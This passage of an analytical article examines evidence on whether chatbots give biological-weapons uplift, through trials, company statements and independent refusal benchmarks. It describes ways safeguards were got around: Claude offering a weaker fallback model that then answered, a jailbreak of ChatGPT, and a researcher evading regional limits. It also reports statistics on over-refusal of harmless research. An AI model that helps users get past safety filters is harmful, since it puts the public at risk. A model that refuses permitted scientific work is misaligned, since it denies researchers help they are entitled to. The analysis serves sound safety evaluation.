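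But the trial is weaker evidence of no uplift than the headline result suggests. The ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. Only nine participants succeeded, so that figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

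The other results lean modestly towards uplift. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate is consistent with a small benefit and makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these participants using these models.

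Some hands-on skills were easier to pick up than others. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which surprised the researchers because people normally learn this from a mentor. In a small 2024 pilot by Anthropic, all eight participants also did surprisingly well on basic laboratory work, whether or not they had Claude. Palacios's argument is therefore much stronger for the whole job than for each part of it.

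The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the study along with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic co-sponsored the study through the Forum, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the design. The AI companies might well have preferred a result showing little uplift, but the researchers registered their main measure before they started and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which would have made it difficult to bias the result without being noticed.

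The researchers warned against using their findings to estimate the worst case, because they had tested mid-2025 models and expected both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. Among the chats in the article, the trial is relevant only to the Deep Research protocol and perhaps the toxin recipe, which involve laboratory work. It can't show whether ChatGPT's balloon modelling or Gemini's advice on airport security would help anyone, because participants didn't have to plan or carry out an attack.

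### Questions that are hard to search for

Other evidence challenges the idea that chatbots only repeat what people could find for themselves. The "94% of expert virologists" figure comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, explains how the test works. Fifty-seven virologists helped write its 322 multiple-choice questions. Many are based on problems from their own experiments, and many include images. The virologists tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

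Each expert answered test questions in their own speciality that they had not written or reviewed. GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 outscored 75%, and OpenAI's o1 outscored 89%. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than o1.

Transformer reported that the experts found the questions very hard even with internet access. This matters for the web baseline because the experts knew what to search for. If a chatbot correctly answers a question that a specialist with a search engine gets wrong, "it's all online" is a poor description of what the chatbot adds, even if every relevant fact is on a website somewhere. Götting suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit because, unlike a language model, they can't hold and connect so many scattered pieces of information without years of experience.

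The test still measures answers, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a more recent model's scores, describes it as covering practical knowledge and leaving out explicitly hazardous material. This evidence falls far short of supporting AI Frontiers' claim that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". That estimate assumes that hundreds of millions of people could use a virologist's knowledge because a chatbot has it. The laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt this, since many participants had access to a high-scoring model and still couldn't finish.

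Hong and colleagues thought the explanation might be who was asking the questions. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In a test closer to the subject of the Times chats, Anthropic had asked participants to spend up to two days writing a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps, and counted critical failures.

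People who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic noted that a 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic thought the change reflected better models. It is hard to be sure of this because the two experiments involved different people and procedures, but a finding of no uplift can go out of date within a couple of years.

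This trial counts against the companies' position because it made the comparison their argument calls for, and the web baseline did worse. Anthropic presented the results as relevant to a "non-expert malicious actor", so the companies can't dismiss the trial as a finding about virologists. The trial was also one of the companies' own, and its results were public seven months before Sanderford spoke to the Times.

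Her distinction between text and action still holds, though, because even a better plan has to be carried out. Anthropic itself called such trials imperfect stand-ins for a real attempt, which would also require materials, practical skill and persistence. The participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards, whereas an ordinary user would run into refusals and, on some models, classifiers. The trial therefore shows how much Opus 4 could help, but probably overstates how much it would help a member of the public.

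The results of the two trials are compatible. In 2025 a chatbot could considerably improve a written plan but helped a beginner much less with laboratory work. The weather-balloon chat is closer to the planning trial, and the Deep Research protocol is closer to the laboratory trial, so neither result applies to all the transcripts.

### People who already have the skills

Trained biologists, whom neither trial included, may gain the most from both kinds of help. They can already do much of the bench work and can spot a wrong reagent before wasting a week on it. If Hong and colleagues are right that beginners struggled partly because they couldn't judge the chatbots' answers, the same chatbots should be more useful to people who can. Hong and colleagues also cited other studies in which AI systems had helped trained researchers work faster. Google's outside testers had also found Gemini 3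 Pro more useful to people with technical training.

Kuhn was talking about these people when he said the balloon chat could help skilled biologists, and Hanke was also commenting on planning. Both men knew about the reassuring laboratory result. Kuhn sat on the trial's advisory board, and Hanke was on the committee that, without knowing who had used AI, decided which participants had taken part fully enough to count in one of the analyses.

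Kuhn therefore disagrees directly with OpenAI, whose spokesperson said the balloon chat would not meaningfully increase "someone's" ability to cause harm. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT had modelled pollen, and that a skilled person could find similar models of airborne particles in the scientific literature. That may be right, but OpenAI would need to make an argument about skilled people, and its printed reply doesn't include one. That defence also fits badly with ChatGPT's first answer, which called this kind of modelling "too easy to repurpose for harm". A chatbot's warning is weak evidence about risk, but it suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to treat the subject with caution.

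The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway is a reason to take planning seriously. The Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 14 people. David Manheim, founder of a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult had failed to work out where and how to release the sarin. A more effective release could have killed hundreds or perhaps thousands. Götting said researchers understood this operational side of biological weapons less well than the laboratory side, and most tests of AI models concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen.

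Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, but there are good arguments against this view. Skilled people have less to learn and can get more out of a search engine than beginners can. They also rarely want to carry out a biological attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet such attacks have remained extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

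Her point is about how likely an attack is, and it would hold even if chatbots were very helpful. It should make people less afraid of biologists in general, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular conversation would fail to help the rare biologist who wanted to cause harm.

### The Gujarat arrest

The suspect in Gujarat was a physician, so he had some relevant training, though he was not a specialist in toxins as far as anyone has reported. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, written the week of his arrest, dates the arrest to 7 November 2025. The Times put it in August and probably had the month wrong.

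Police accused him of trying to make ricin, a plant toxin. An official close to the investigation told ThePrint that he had bought equipment and raw materials and started the process but had not finished it. The official also said that the process "seemed to be perfect", although forensic scientists had yet to establish how pure the material was. These remarks are hard to reconcile, and the official made them without knowing the forensic results.

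OpenAI's spokesperson relied on public reports and described what the physician had looked for, but not what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI did not say whether it had identified his account and read his conversations. The information may well have been online already, but the reply does not show whether ChatGPT organised it for him, corrected his mistakes or refused to help.

There is still a fairly good case that the chatbot added little to what the doctor could do, because he had other sources. Alexe, drawing on a security company's assessment, reported that he used ordinary search engines as well as at least one chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers. ThePrint reported that poisons such as ricin are common in the literature of the Islamic State branch he allegedly worked for. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported in May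 that India's National Investigation Agency had charged him and two other men, alleging that handlers abroad guided them. Its account of the charges does not mention a chatbot.

People were trying to use ricin as a weapon long before chatbots existed. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the material was so impure. Given that record, an unfinished batch in 2025 doesn't show that ChatGPT made a decisive difference, though the failure doesn't rule out that it made some difference.

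### What it would take to check the claims

Most of the text is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the companies' replies. Google said the information in its chats was harmless, but it did not name the biologists who had reviewed them or publish their reasoning.

Some of the claims would be much easier to check than others. For the livestock ranking, Google could list public sources that name the same five threats and give similar estimates of the damage. If Google is right, the list would reveal nothing new, and a government vet could confirm it in an afternoon. The list would show that the sources exist, but not how long an ordinary person would take to find them.

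Testing OpenAI's claim about the balloon chat would require a comparison like Anthropic's, but with experienced biologists. One group would work on a planning problem with the chatbot and another with only the internet, and outside experts would grade the results without knowing which group had produced them. The problem could be a harmless substitute for the real one, as in the laboratory trial.

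Sanderford's claim is the hardest to test directly, because that would mean making the toxin from Claude's recipe, which nobody should do. Toxicologists could instead read the recipe in confidence and say which steps were wrong or missing, and how hard it would be for a competent chemist to fix them. The difficulty of fixing them matters most, because a recipe with three mistakes may be useless to a beginner but only a nuisance to someone who knows the field.

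## Which models had been tested and what had been fixed

Checking whether a company has fixed a bad answer should be easier than checking whether the answer was dangerous. Someone with the transcript can put the same question to the current chatbot. To interpret the result, they would also need to know which model gave the original answer, and the Times doesn't give an exact version for any of the chats it describes.

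Besides replying to the Times, Google and Anthropic gave a few more details in statements to the business magazine Inc., whose article is reprinted in SarkariForms' *‘Deviousness and cunning’*. OpenAI did not respond to Inc. The table combines what the two articles report. The Times presents the scientists' transcripts as evidence about publicly available models, so the products tested were apparently public, but it doesn't confirm this for each chat.

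| Chat | Model version | Public? | What the company said about the model or its safeguards | Fix reported, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: livestock ranking and airport security | "An earlier model" | Apparently | No longer in the Gemini app; newer models have more safety features | None for these requests |
| Google's Deep Research: virus protocol | Not given | Apparently | Google's newest models would no longer answer | Yes, by Google |
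| ChatGPT: weather balloon | Not given | Apparently | Nothing about the version; OpenAI disputed the harm | None |
| ChatGPT: virus from the 2023 demonstration, after a jailbreak | Not given | Yes | OpenAI regularly monitors for jailbreaks | None |
| Claude: toxin recipe | Not given | Apparently | Anthropic sets aggressive refusal thresholds for biology | None for this request |
| Claude: crop microbe, newer version | Not given | Yes | Offering an older version is intentional | Yes, by Esvelt; the Times then got a refusal |
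| Claude: crop microbe, older version | Not given; probably Sonnet 4 | Yes | Older models are less likely to provide harmful information | None |

The Times quotes none of the three companies as saying it had fixed the published behaviours before releasing the models. Alexe's account is more reassuring, saying that "developers" had said many of the tests used earlier versions and that newer models would refuse some of the most serious prompts, but only Google told the Times either of those things.

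### Google's newest models

Google's spokesperson said Esvelt's livestock and airport chats came from an earlier Gemini model. That model could have been fairly recent, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which was about five months old when the article appeared.

Google told Inc. that the model was no longer available in the Gemini app. This helps ordinary users, because a safer new model doesn't help much while people can still choose the old one. But Google also supplies Gemini to developers, and its statement, as Inc. paraphrased it, covers only the app.

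Google did not say that its newer models would refuse the livestock question, and it had little reason to make them refuse, since its experts considered the information harmless. The newest Gemini might well have given the same ranking, and Google would not necessarily have seen that as a failure.

Google made a much stronger claim about the virus protocol. Its spokesperson told the Times that Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including that one. In the other cases, no company told the newspaper that a published request would now fail.

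Google didn't identify the other serious requests, say when the change had happened, or explain whether the model itself or a filter would refuse. The Midwestern scientist had used Deep Research, so anyone checking Google's claim properly would need to repeat his request in that tool as well as in an ordinary Gemini chat. The Times does not report trying this. After Google's claim, it cites a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. Both could be true, since a model can refuse one request and answer many others, but the report is a good reason not to accept Google's claim without testing it.

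### OpenAI's missing versions

In its printed replies, OpenAI did not mention model versions or fixes. Esvelt's balloon chat almost certainly came from a model older than GPT-5.5, because scientists had shared transcripts with the newspaper over several months and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only six days before the article. OpenAI could have pointed this out, as Google did for Gemini. The version matters because OpenAI gave its stronger biological protections to some ChatGPT models but not to the Instant models then available.

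OpenAI disputed that the balloon chat was harmful, which might explain why it didn't mention a fix. But ChatGPT had first refused to model the spread of pollen and then modelled it. One of those responses was wrong, depending on whether the request was acceptable, so OpenAI had something to correct. Its reply doesn't make clear which one it considered wrong.

The jailbreak is harder to explain away because the Times used only a standard approach. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company regularly monitored for such vulnerabilities. The Times doesn't report a fix, however, and monitoring should catch well-known jailbreaks like this one first.

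Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was speaking about chatbots in general when she told the newspaper that their safeguards were "like a flimsy wooden fence". One successful jailbreak of ChatGPT can't show how often the approach would work, and the article doesn't describe how much detail that jailbreak produced.

### Relman's test before release

The Times describes only Relman's case as a test before release. He would not name the company that hired him, so there is no basis for attributing the test to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for treating their replies as answers to it.

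Wilkins's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* could easily lead readers to conclude, mistakenly, that Relman had tested ChatGPT. The article opens with Relman's test and then reports OpenAI's argument that "this kind of expert stress testing" does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. OpenAI seems to be replying to Relman, but it had said this about the weather-balloon chat.

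The account of the fix also comes from Relman, who said the company added some safety guardrails after his testing but that he found them insufficient. The Times doesn't report what the guardrails were, whether the company added them before the product went on sale, or whether Relman tried his questions again. He may have found the guardrails insufficient because the chatbot still answered his questions, or because he thought the company should restrict a wider range of subjects.

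Early testing is meant to leave time for repairs, and the company does seem to have made some. Relman is a credible witness to that because he had seen the original answers and the company had hired him to look for problems. But his confidentiality agreement makes his account almost impossible to check, and the company can't give its side because it hasn't been named.

### Claude's new filter and the older version

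Anthropic's fix is the best supported in the article. Esvelt, an outsider, said the company had adjusted Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a specific agricultural threat. The Times then asked Claude certain questions about the same microbe, and it refused to answer. That is consistent with Esvelt's account, though the newspaper doesn't report what Claude would have answered before the change.

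Esvelt told the newspaper, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." That is an exaggeration, because AI companies also find problems themselves, but it does seem to describe what happened with this microbe. It doesn't describe the toxin recipe, for which the Times reports no fix. Nobody has said which Claude model produced that recipe, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's real-time classifiers missed it or the model didn't have them. A miss would mean that Anthropic's strongest protection failed, while a lack of classifiers would show the risk of the company's decision to protect its weaker models less.

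The new filter on the crop microbe did not stop the Times from getting an answer. Claude offered an older version as a fallback, and the exchange went like this:

1. The Times asked a newer version of Claude certain questions about the microbe.
2. Claude refused to answer them.
3. It suggested switching to a previous version to continue the conversation.
4. The previous version went into detail about the "optimal conditions" for the microbe to destroy thousands of acres of an important crop.

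The newspaper didn't even have to go looking for a weaker model, because the suggestion came with the refusal.

The Times doesn't name the older version, but it was probably Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says users can continue a blocked chat with Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures" and may be able to help. In May 2026, a technology forum user named pell quoted a notice from the newer Opus 4.7 that also offered Sonnet 4, and another user quoted the same offer from Sonnet 4.6 (*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*). Sonnet 4 had none of the real-time classifiers that Anthropic ran on those newer models.

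The forum posts also show why Anthropic wanted a fallback. An answer from an older model is much better than none for someone in pell's position, who had only asked how Claude would develop a vaccine when the filter stopped the conversation. Questions about the virus itself went through in a new chat, but the filter stopped that chat too when pell returned to the vaccine. Anthropic acknowledged in the notice that its filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats".

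Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* gave software developers similar advice. (An API lets a developer's program send requests to Claude.) It suggested that programs detect a blocked request and automatically retry it with Sonnet 4. In an app built this way, the user might never learn that the first model had refused. Anthropic also advised developers to log blocked requests so they could look for patterns in the false alarms.

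According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Sonnet 4, and it withdrew the model from its API on 15 June. The announcement came 15 days before the Times article, so the retirement was not a response to it. Anthropic regularly retires old models, partly to free up computing capacity for new ones. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so Sonnet 4 may have stayed available longer there.

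### Whether an older model is a safer one

Sanderford, whom Wilkins identifies as Anthropic's head of trust, safety policy and enforcement, told the Times that offering an older version was intentional. She said older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

She probably meant that an older model's answer would be less useful to an attacker. If she meant that an older model is less likely to answer a harmful question, the newspaper's own test contradicts her, because the older Claude answered and the newer one refused. The help someone gets from a chatbot depends on both what the model can do and what it will refuse, so a less capable model that answers can help an attacker more than a better model that refuses.

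Suppose a chemistry teacher won't tell a pupil how to make fireworks and suggests asking an older brother instead. The brother probably knows much less chemistry, so the suggestion is fairly safe if the pupil needs an expert, but not if the brother happens to know the answer.

Anthropic told Inc. that it matches its safeguards to what each model can do, and that the older models "would not provide meaningful uplift". This is a stronger claim than Sanderford's, and Anthropic's defence depends on it, because an older model can be much less dangerous than the newest one and still give an attacker real help.

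Anthropic's earlier tests of Sonnet 4 gave it reasonable evidence about weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had been "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4.

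That evidence is much less useful for the crop microbe. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's stronger models appeared on a long and difficult virology task, but a question about the conditions in which a microbe thrives may depend mostly on recall of published research. An older model might do that nearly as well as a new one. If Esvelt is right, Anthropic had changed its filters specifically for this microbe, and it is unclear what that change achieved if the older version's answer was just as good.

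Anthropic could put the newspaper's questions to both models with the filters off and have plant disease specialists compare the answers without knowing which model produced them. Offering the older model would be defensible if the newer one's answers were far more useful. If the answers were about equally useful, the filter would be inconveniencing people without protecting any crops. Neither Anthropic nor the Times has reported such a comparison.

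#### A researcher who used the weaker models

The September report describes a case directly relevant to Sanderford's argument. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a working scientist outside the United States had been using Claude to plan experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The scientist had got around the company's regional restrictions and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic did not claim that the scientist intended any harm.

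The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic announced that model's retirement, on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic described the help as limited, "primarily clerical", and substantially less than a stronger model would have given. It concluded that its safeguards had forced the researcher onto "weaker and less safeguarded models".

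This supports the defence to some extent. The filters kept the best models away from dangerous work, as Anthropic intended, and the weaker ones could not do expert-level biology. But the help that Anthropic called clerical included proposing and designing studies, which most scientists would consider central to research. The researcher also found the weaker models useful enough to keep using them for weeks. Anthropic estimated the uplift itself, and outsiders can't check the estimate without the conversations.

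The case also shows that retiring one old model doesn't solve the problem if another with similar safeguards is still available. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher found Sonnet 4 through an offer in a blocked chat or chose it from a menu. If the researcher used the menu, removing the offer would have made no difference.

A person whom Claude refuses can also go to another company. In a separate case in the same report, a platform for virologists automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. So even if Claude refused without a fallback, the user might still get an answer. This is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, but it would excuse almost any weak safeguard as long as another company had a weaker one.

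#### What Anthropic changed about the fallback

Anthropic kept using a fallback for its later models, but chose much better-protected models as the fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, explained that a blocked biology request to Claude Fable 5 went to Opus 5, which was less capable in biology and so could not help a malicious user as much. Sanderford had given the same reasoning in April.

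The switch had also become automatic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude reruns the blocked request on the less capable model and labels the answer with that model's name. Users can turn the feature off, and API users have to set it up themselves.

The main improvement is that Opus 5 has its own classifiers. If they block the request too, the user has to edit the message and try again. Opus 5 is also far more capable than Sonnet 4, so its classifiers have more to block. Anthropic does not pass every blocked request to another model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning outright. Anthropic could have treated questions about the crop microbe the same way in April.

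## How often the models refused in independent tests

Between May and July 2026, three research teams published tests that put the same large set of questions to many models and counted the refusals. Such tests are needed to measure how often chatbots answer dangerous questions, because a few transcripts can show only that they sometimes do.

### SecureBio's test

The largest came from a team at SecureBio. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on every one. The prompts fall into three groups:

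- 249 cover the narrow subjects that the researchers consider most dangerous. They think models should refuse these for practically everyone.
- 149 cover dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the general public, but verified scientists should be able to get answers, much as Esvelt proposes.
- 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. Sixty of these are on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as biosafety policy, and the rest are on ordinary biology.

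The first two groups make up the 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for an ordinary user. The researchers sent every prompt to every model ten times, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

A request blocked by the company's own system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the reply by voting on whether it contained the specific substance of what the prompt requested. A reply that did so counted as an answer even if it included a warning or left part of the task undone, while a reply that offered only generalities counted as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time. By these rules, ChatGPT's weather-balloon chat would probably count as an answer.

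Several AI companies helped fund the test's development. Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis, and did not see the paper before submission. Cassidy Nelson, a critic of the companies who compared chatbot safeguards to a flimsy fence, reviewed the paper, and her think tank helped define the categories of risk.

### What the rates mean for 398 prompts

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the time when the researchers first tested it, on 11 May 2026, and 73.5% of the time on 2 July. Someone who sent it each of the 398 prompts once could expect about 217 answers at the May rate and about 105 at the July rate.

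The same arithmetic for some of the other models gives these figures:

| Model | Date of test | Refusal rate | Refused, out of 398 | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 April | 96.4% | 384 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 July | 95.0% | 378 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 181 | 217 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 July | 73.5% | 293 | 105 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 267 | 131 |
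| GPT-5.5 | 2 July | 52.3% | 208 | 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 April | 28.1% | 112 | 286 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of all 52 models. The lowest was 5.6%, for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

The last column shows how often a model supplied the substance of what the prompt requested. The researchers did not record whether the answers were correct, complete or useful, so the rates can't settle the argument about uplift.

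The test also differs from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the rates. The researchers sent single messages in English through each company's API, with no jailbreaks, follow-up questions or web searches. A persistent user might get more answers than they did, but a company's own app might have extra filters, or the company might suspend the user's account after a few attempts.

### Gemini's new filter

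Google said on 29 April that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" of the published requests. When the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 May, it answered more than half of the hazardous prompts. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash refused fewer than half on 21 May.

This doesn't disprove Google's claim, because the researchers did not repeat the Midwestern scientist's request or test Deep Research. But if Google meant that Gemini now generally refused dangerous biology questions, that was not true in May.

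By July Gemini was much stricter. In May all of its refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all were blocks at the API level. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) attributes this to a new or stricter filter around the model, not a change in the model's own behaviour. The change seems to have had very little effect on other users, since Gemini's score on the 144 harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points.

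The timing is the only evidence that the Times article led to the change, and Google could have been working on the filter for months. The article made ChatGPT look at least as bad as Gemini, yet GPT-5.5 refused less in July than in May.

#### The unnamed report

The New York Times didn't name the "new report" that ranked Google's latest model below other leading chatbots, and no published source appears to identify it. It probably wasn't BioTIER, because Marshall and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro until after the article appeared. The other two teams were also still collecting their material or running their tests in May.

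The first BioTIER results agree with the report, whichever it was. Gemini's refusal rate in May was 45.5%, well below the rates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 (95.5%) and xAI's Grok 4.20 (80.2%). By 2 July, Gemini refused more often than both GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, and Grok's rate had fallen to 68.0%. The newspaper's statement was probably fair when it appeared, but it was out of date about two months later.

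### GPT-5.5 became less strict

All three companies told the Times that they were constantly improving their systems. GPT-5.5's results are hard to square with that, at least if improvement means refusing more dangerous requests. Its rate fell by about 15 percentage points in seven weeks, or roughly 59 more answers for someone sending all 398 prompts. (SecureBio's own summary attributes the fall to GPT-5.5 Pro, but the paper lists a second test only for GPT-5.5.)

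OpenAI's policy allows some general help with dual-use subjects, so the company may not have intended to refuse everything on SecureBio's list. That could reasonably explain a score below 100%, but it explains the fall less well, because the changes were spread broadly across the hazardous subjects. Marshall and colleagues do not say what caused the changes.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a different problem in an early version of that model, which the group tested in late October with OpenAI's biological filters turned off. On one set of hazardous requests, the model refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier unreleased models had refused every time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI quickly supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

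The versions with full safeguards had always refused those requests, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the weakness, but someone who got past the filter could have exploited it. The episode supports a milder version of Esvelt's remark that experts have to warn the companies.

### Claude's newest models and its older ones

Independent tests of Anthropic's strongest models support its statement that it had set aggressive refusal thresholds for biology. Eight of the Claude Opus and Sonnet versions that Marshall and colleagues tested refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts. Of the four models they tested twice, only Opus 4.8 had nearly the same refusal rate both times.

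Even these models answered many of the 12 prompts on one subject, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons. Sonnet 4.6 usually answered six and Opus 4.8 ten, while most of the 52 models answered all 12. Either the companies have overlooked this subject or they consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does.

Anthropic's statement doesn't hold for its weaker models. Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the hazardous prompts, and Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%. Neither model had the real-time classifiers, and Sonnet 4 was the fallback model.

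Of 398 prompts, Sonnet 4.6 would refuse about 384, and Sonnet 4 would answer about 286. At most 14 of those 286 could be prompts that Sonnet 4.6 also answered, so someone who retried the refused prompts on Sonnet 4 would get answers to at least 272 of the 384.

Sanderford's defence of the fallback therefore depends on the older model's answers being less useful. BioTIER can't test that, because nobody graded the quality of the answers.

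A person could also switch from Claude to another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and there were only ten that every model reliably refused. Anthropic's strictness can still help if the more permissive models give worse answers.

### How much harmless work the models refused

Sanderford had told the Times that Anthropic accepted "some over-refusal". Most models answered more than 98% of SecureBio's 144 harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and refused about 34. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

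SecureBio thinks this problem mainly affects subjects close to dangerous ones, and most of the refused prompts were on such subjects. But ten of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 refused in at least seven of ten attempts were on ordinary subjects, including protein engineering, structural biology and stem cells, so a student could get these refusals without asking about anything close to a dangerous pathogen.

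The harmless prompts also tended to be short and conceptual, which may have made over-refusal look rarer than it is for working scientists. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used tasks much closer to research in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 141 protein-design requests in 47 sets of three. Each set repeated the same task with three proteins: a harmless human one, one from a more dangerous organism, and one in the highest risk group, which they call dual-use. They tested 19 models in May 2026, five times on each request.

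These are the refusal rates for some of the best-known models, with the gap between the harmless and dual-use requests:

| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
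| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

Opus 4.7 refused about three-quarters of the requests about harmless human proteins, so "some over-refusal" considerably understates the problem for someone designing proteins. Together, the four Claude models in the test refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme.

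GPT-5.5 had a similar problem, even though it answered nearly all of SecureBio's harmless prompts. OpenAI may therefore have had a good reason to relax its safeguards between May and July. That would explain GPT-5.5's lower BioTIER score more sympathetically, but it is only a guess.

It is safer to compare models within one test than to compare one model's scores across two. For example, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused almost everything in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. Different prompts might explain part of the gap, and the researchers' settings or the service they used to reach the model might explain some of the rest.

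#### The cost to researchers

A refusal can be more disruptive in automated research than in a chat. Weidener and colleagues focused on software that uses a language model to run a series of steps, such as predicting a protein's shape and then designing something to bind to it. If the model refuses one step, the whole series stops.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested models on work of this kind in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They gave each model files and software tools and let it work through the task. Sixty-one of the tasks were routine and adapted from published research, and 46 were fictional and concealed a biological hazard. Jens Kuhn, one of the experts who assessed the chats for the Times, was among the researchers.

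The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of the study, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, described using leading AI models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." He works at American Wetware, a bioengineering company. The RefusalBench team also works at a company and had run into refusals in its own work. People in that position have an obvious interest in looser safeguards, but they are also the most likely to know how much the safeguards hinder their work. None of the three studies measured how much time scientists lost or how many projects they abandoned, so the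 total effect on research is unknown.

### Why refusing often is not the same as judging well

A model that refuses every biology question would get a perfect score on SecureBio's 398 hazardous prompts, so the test also includes harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses questions it should answer.

Weidener and colleagues measured judgement by the gap in the table's last column, which is Youden's J when written as a fraction. A model that refuses everything or answers everything has a gap of zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in RefusalBench but almost no gap. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Opus 4.7 overall, but it separated harmless requests from dual-use ones much better.

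Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of the 23 were harmless. Both models refused every dual-use request, so the extra refusals added no protection in this test.

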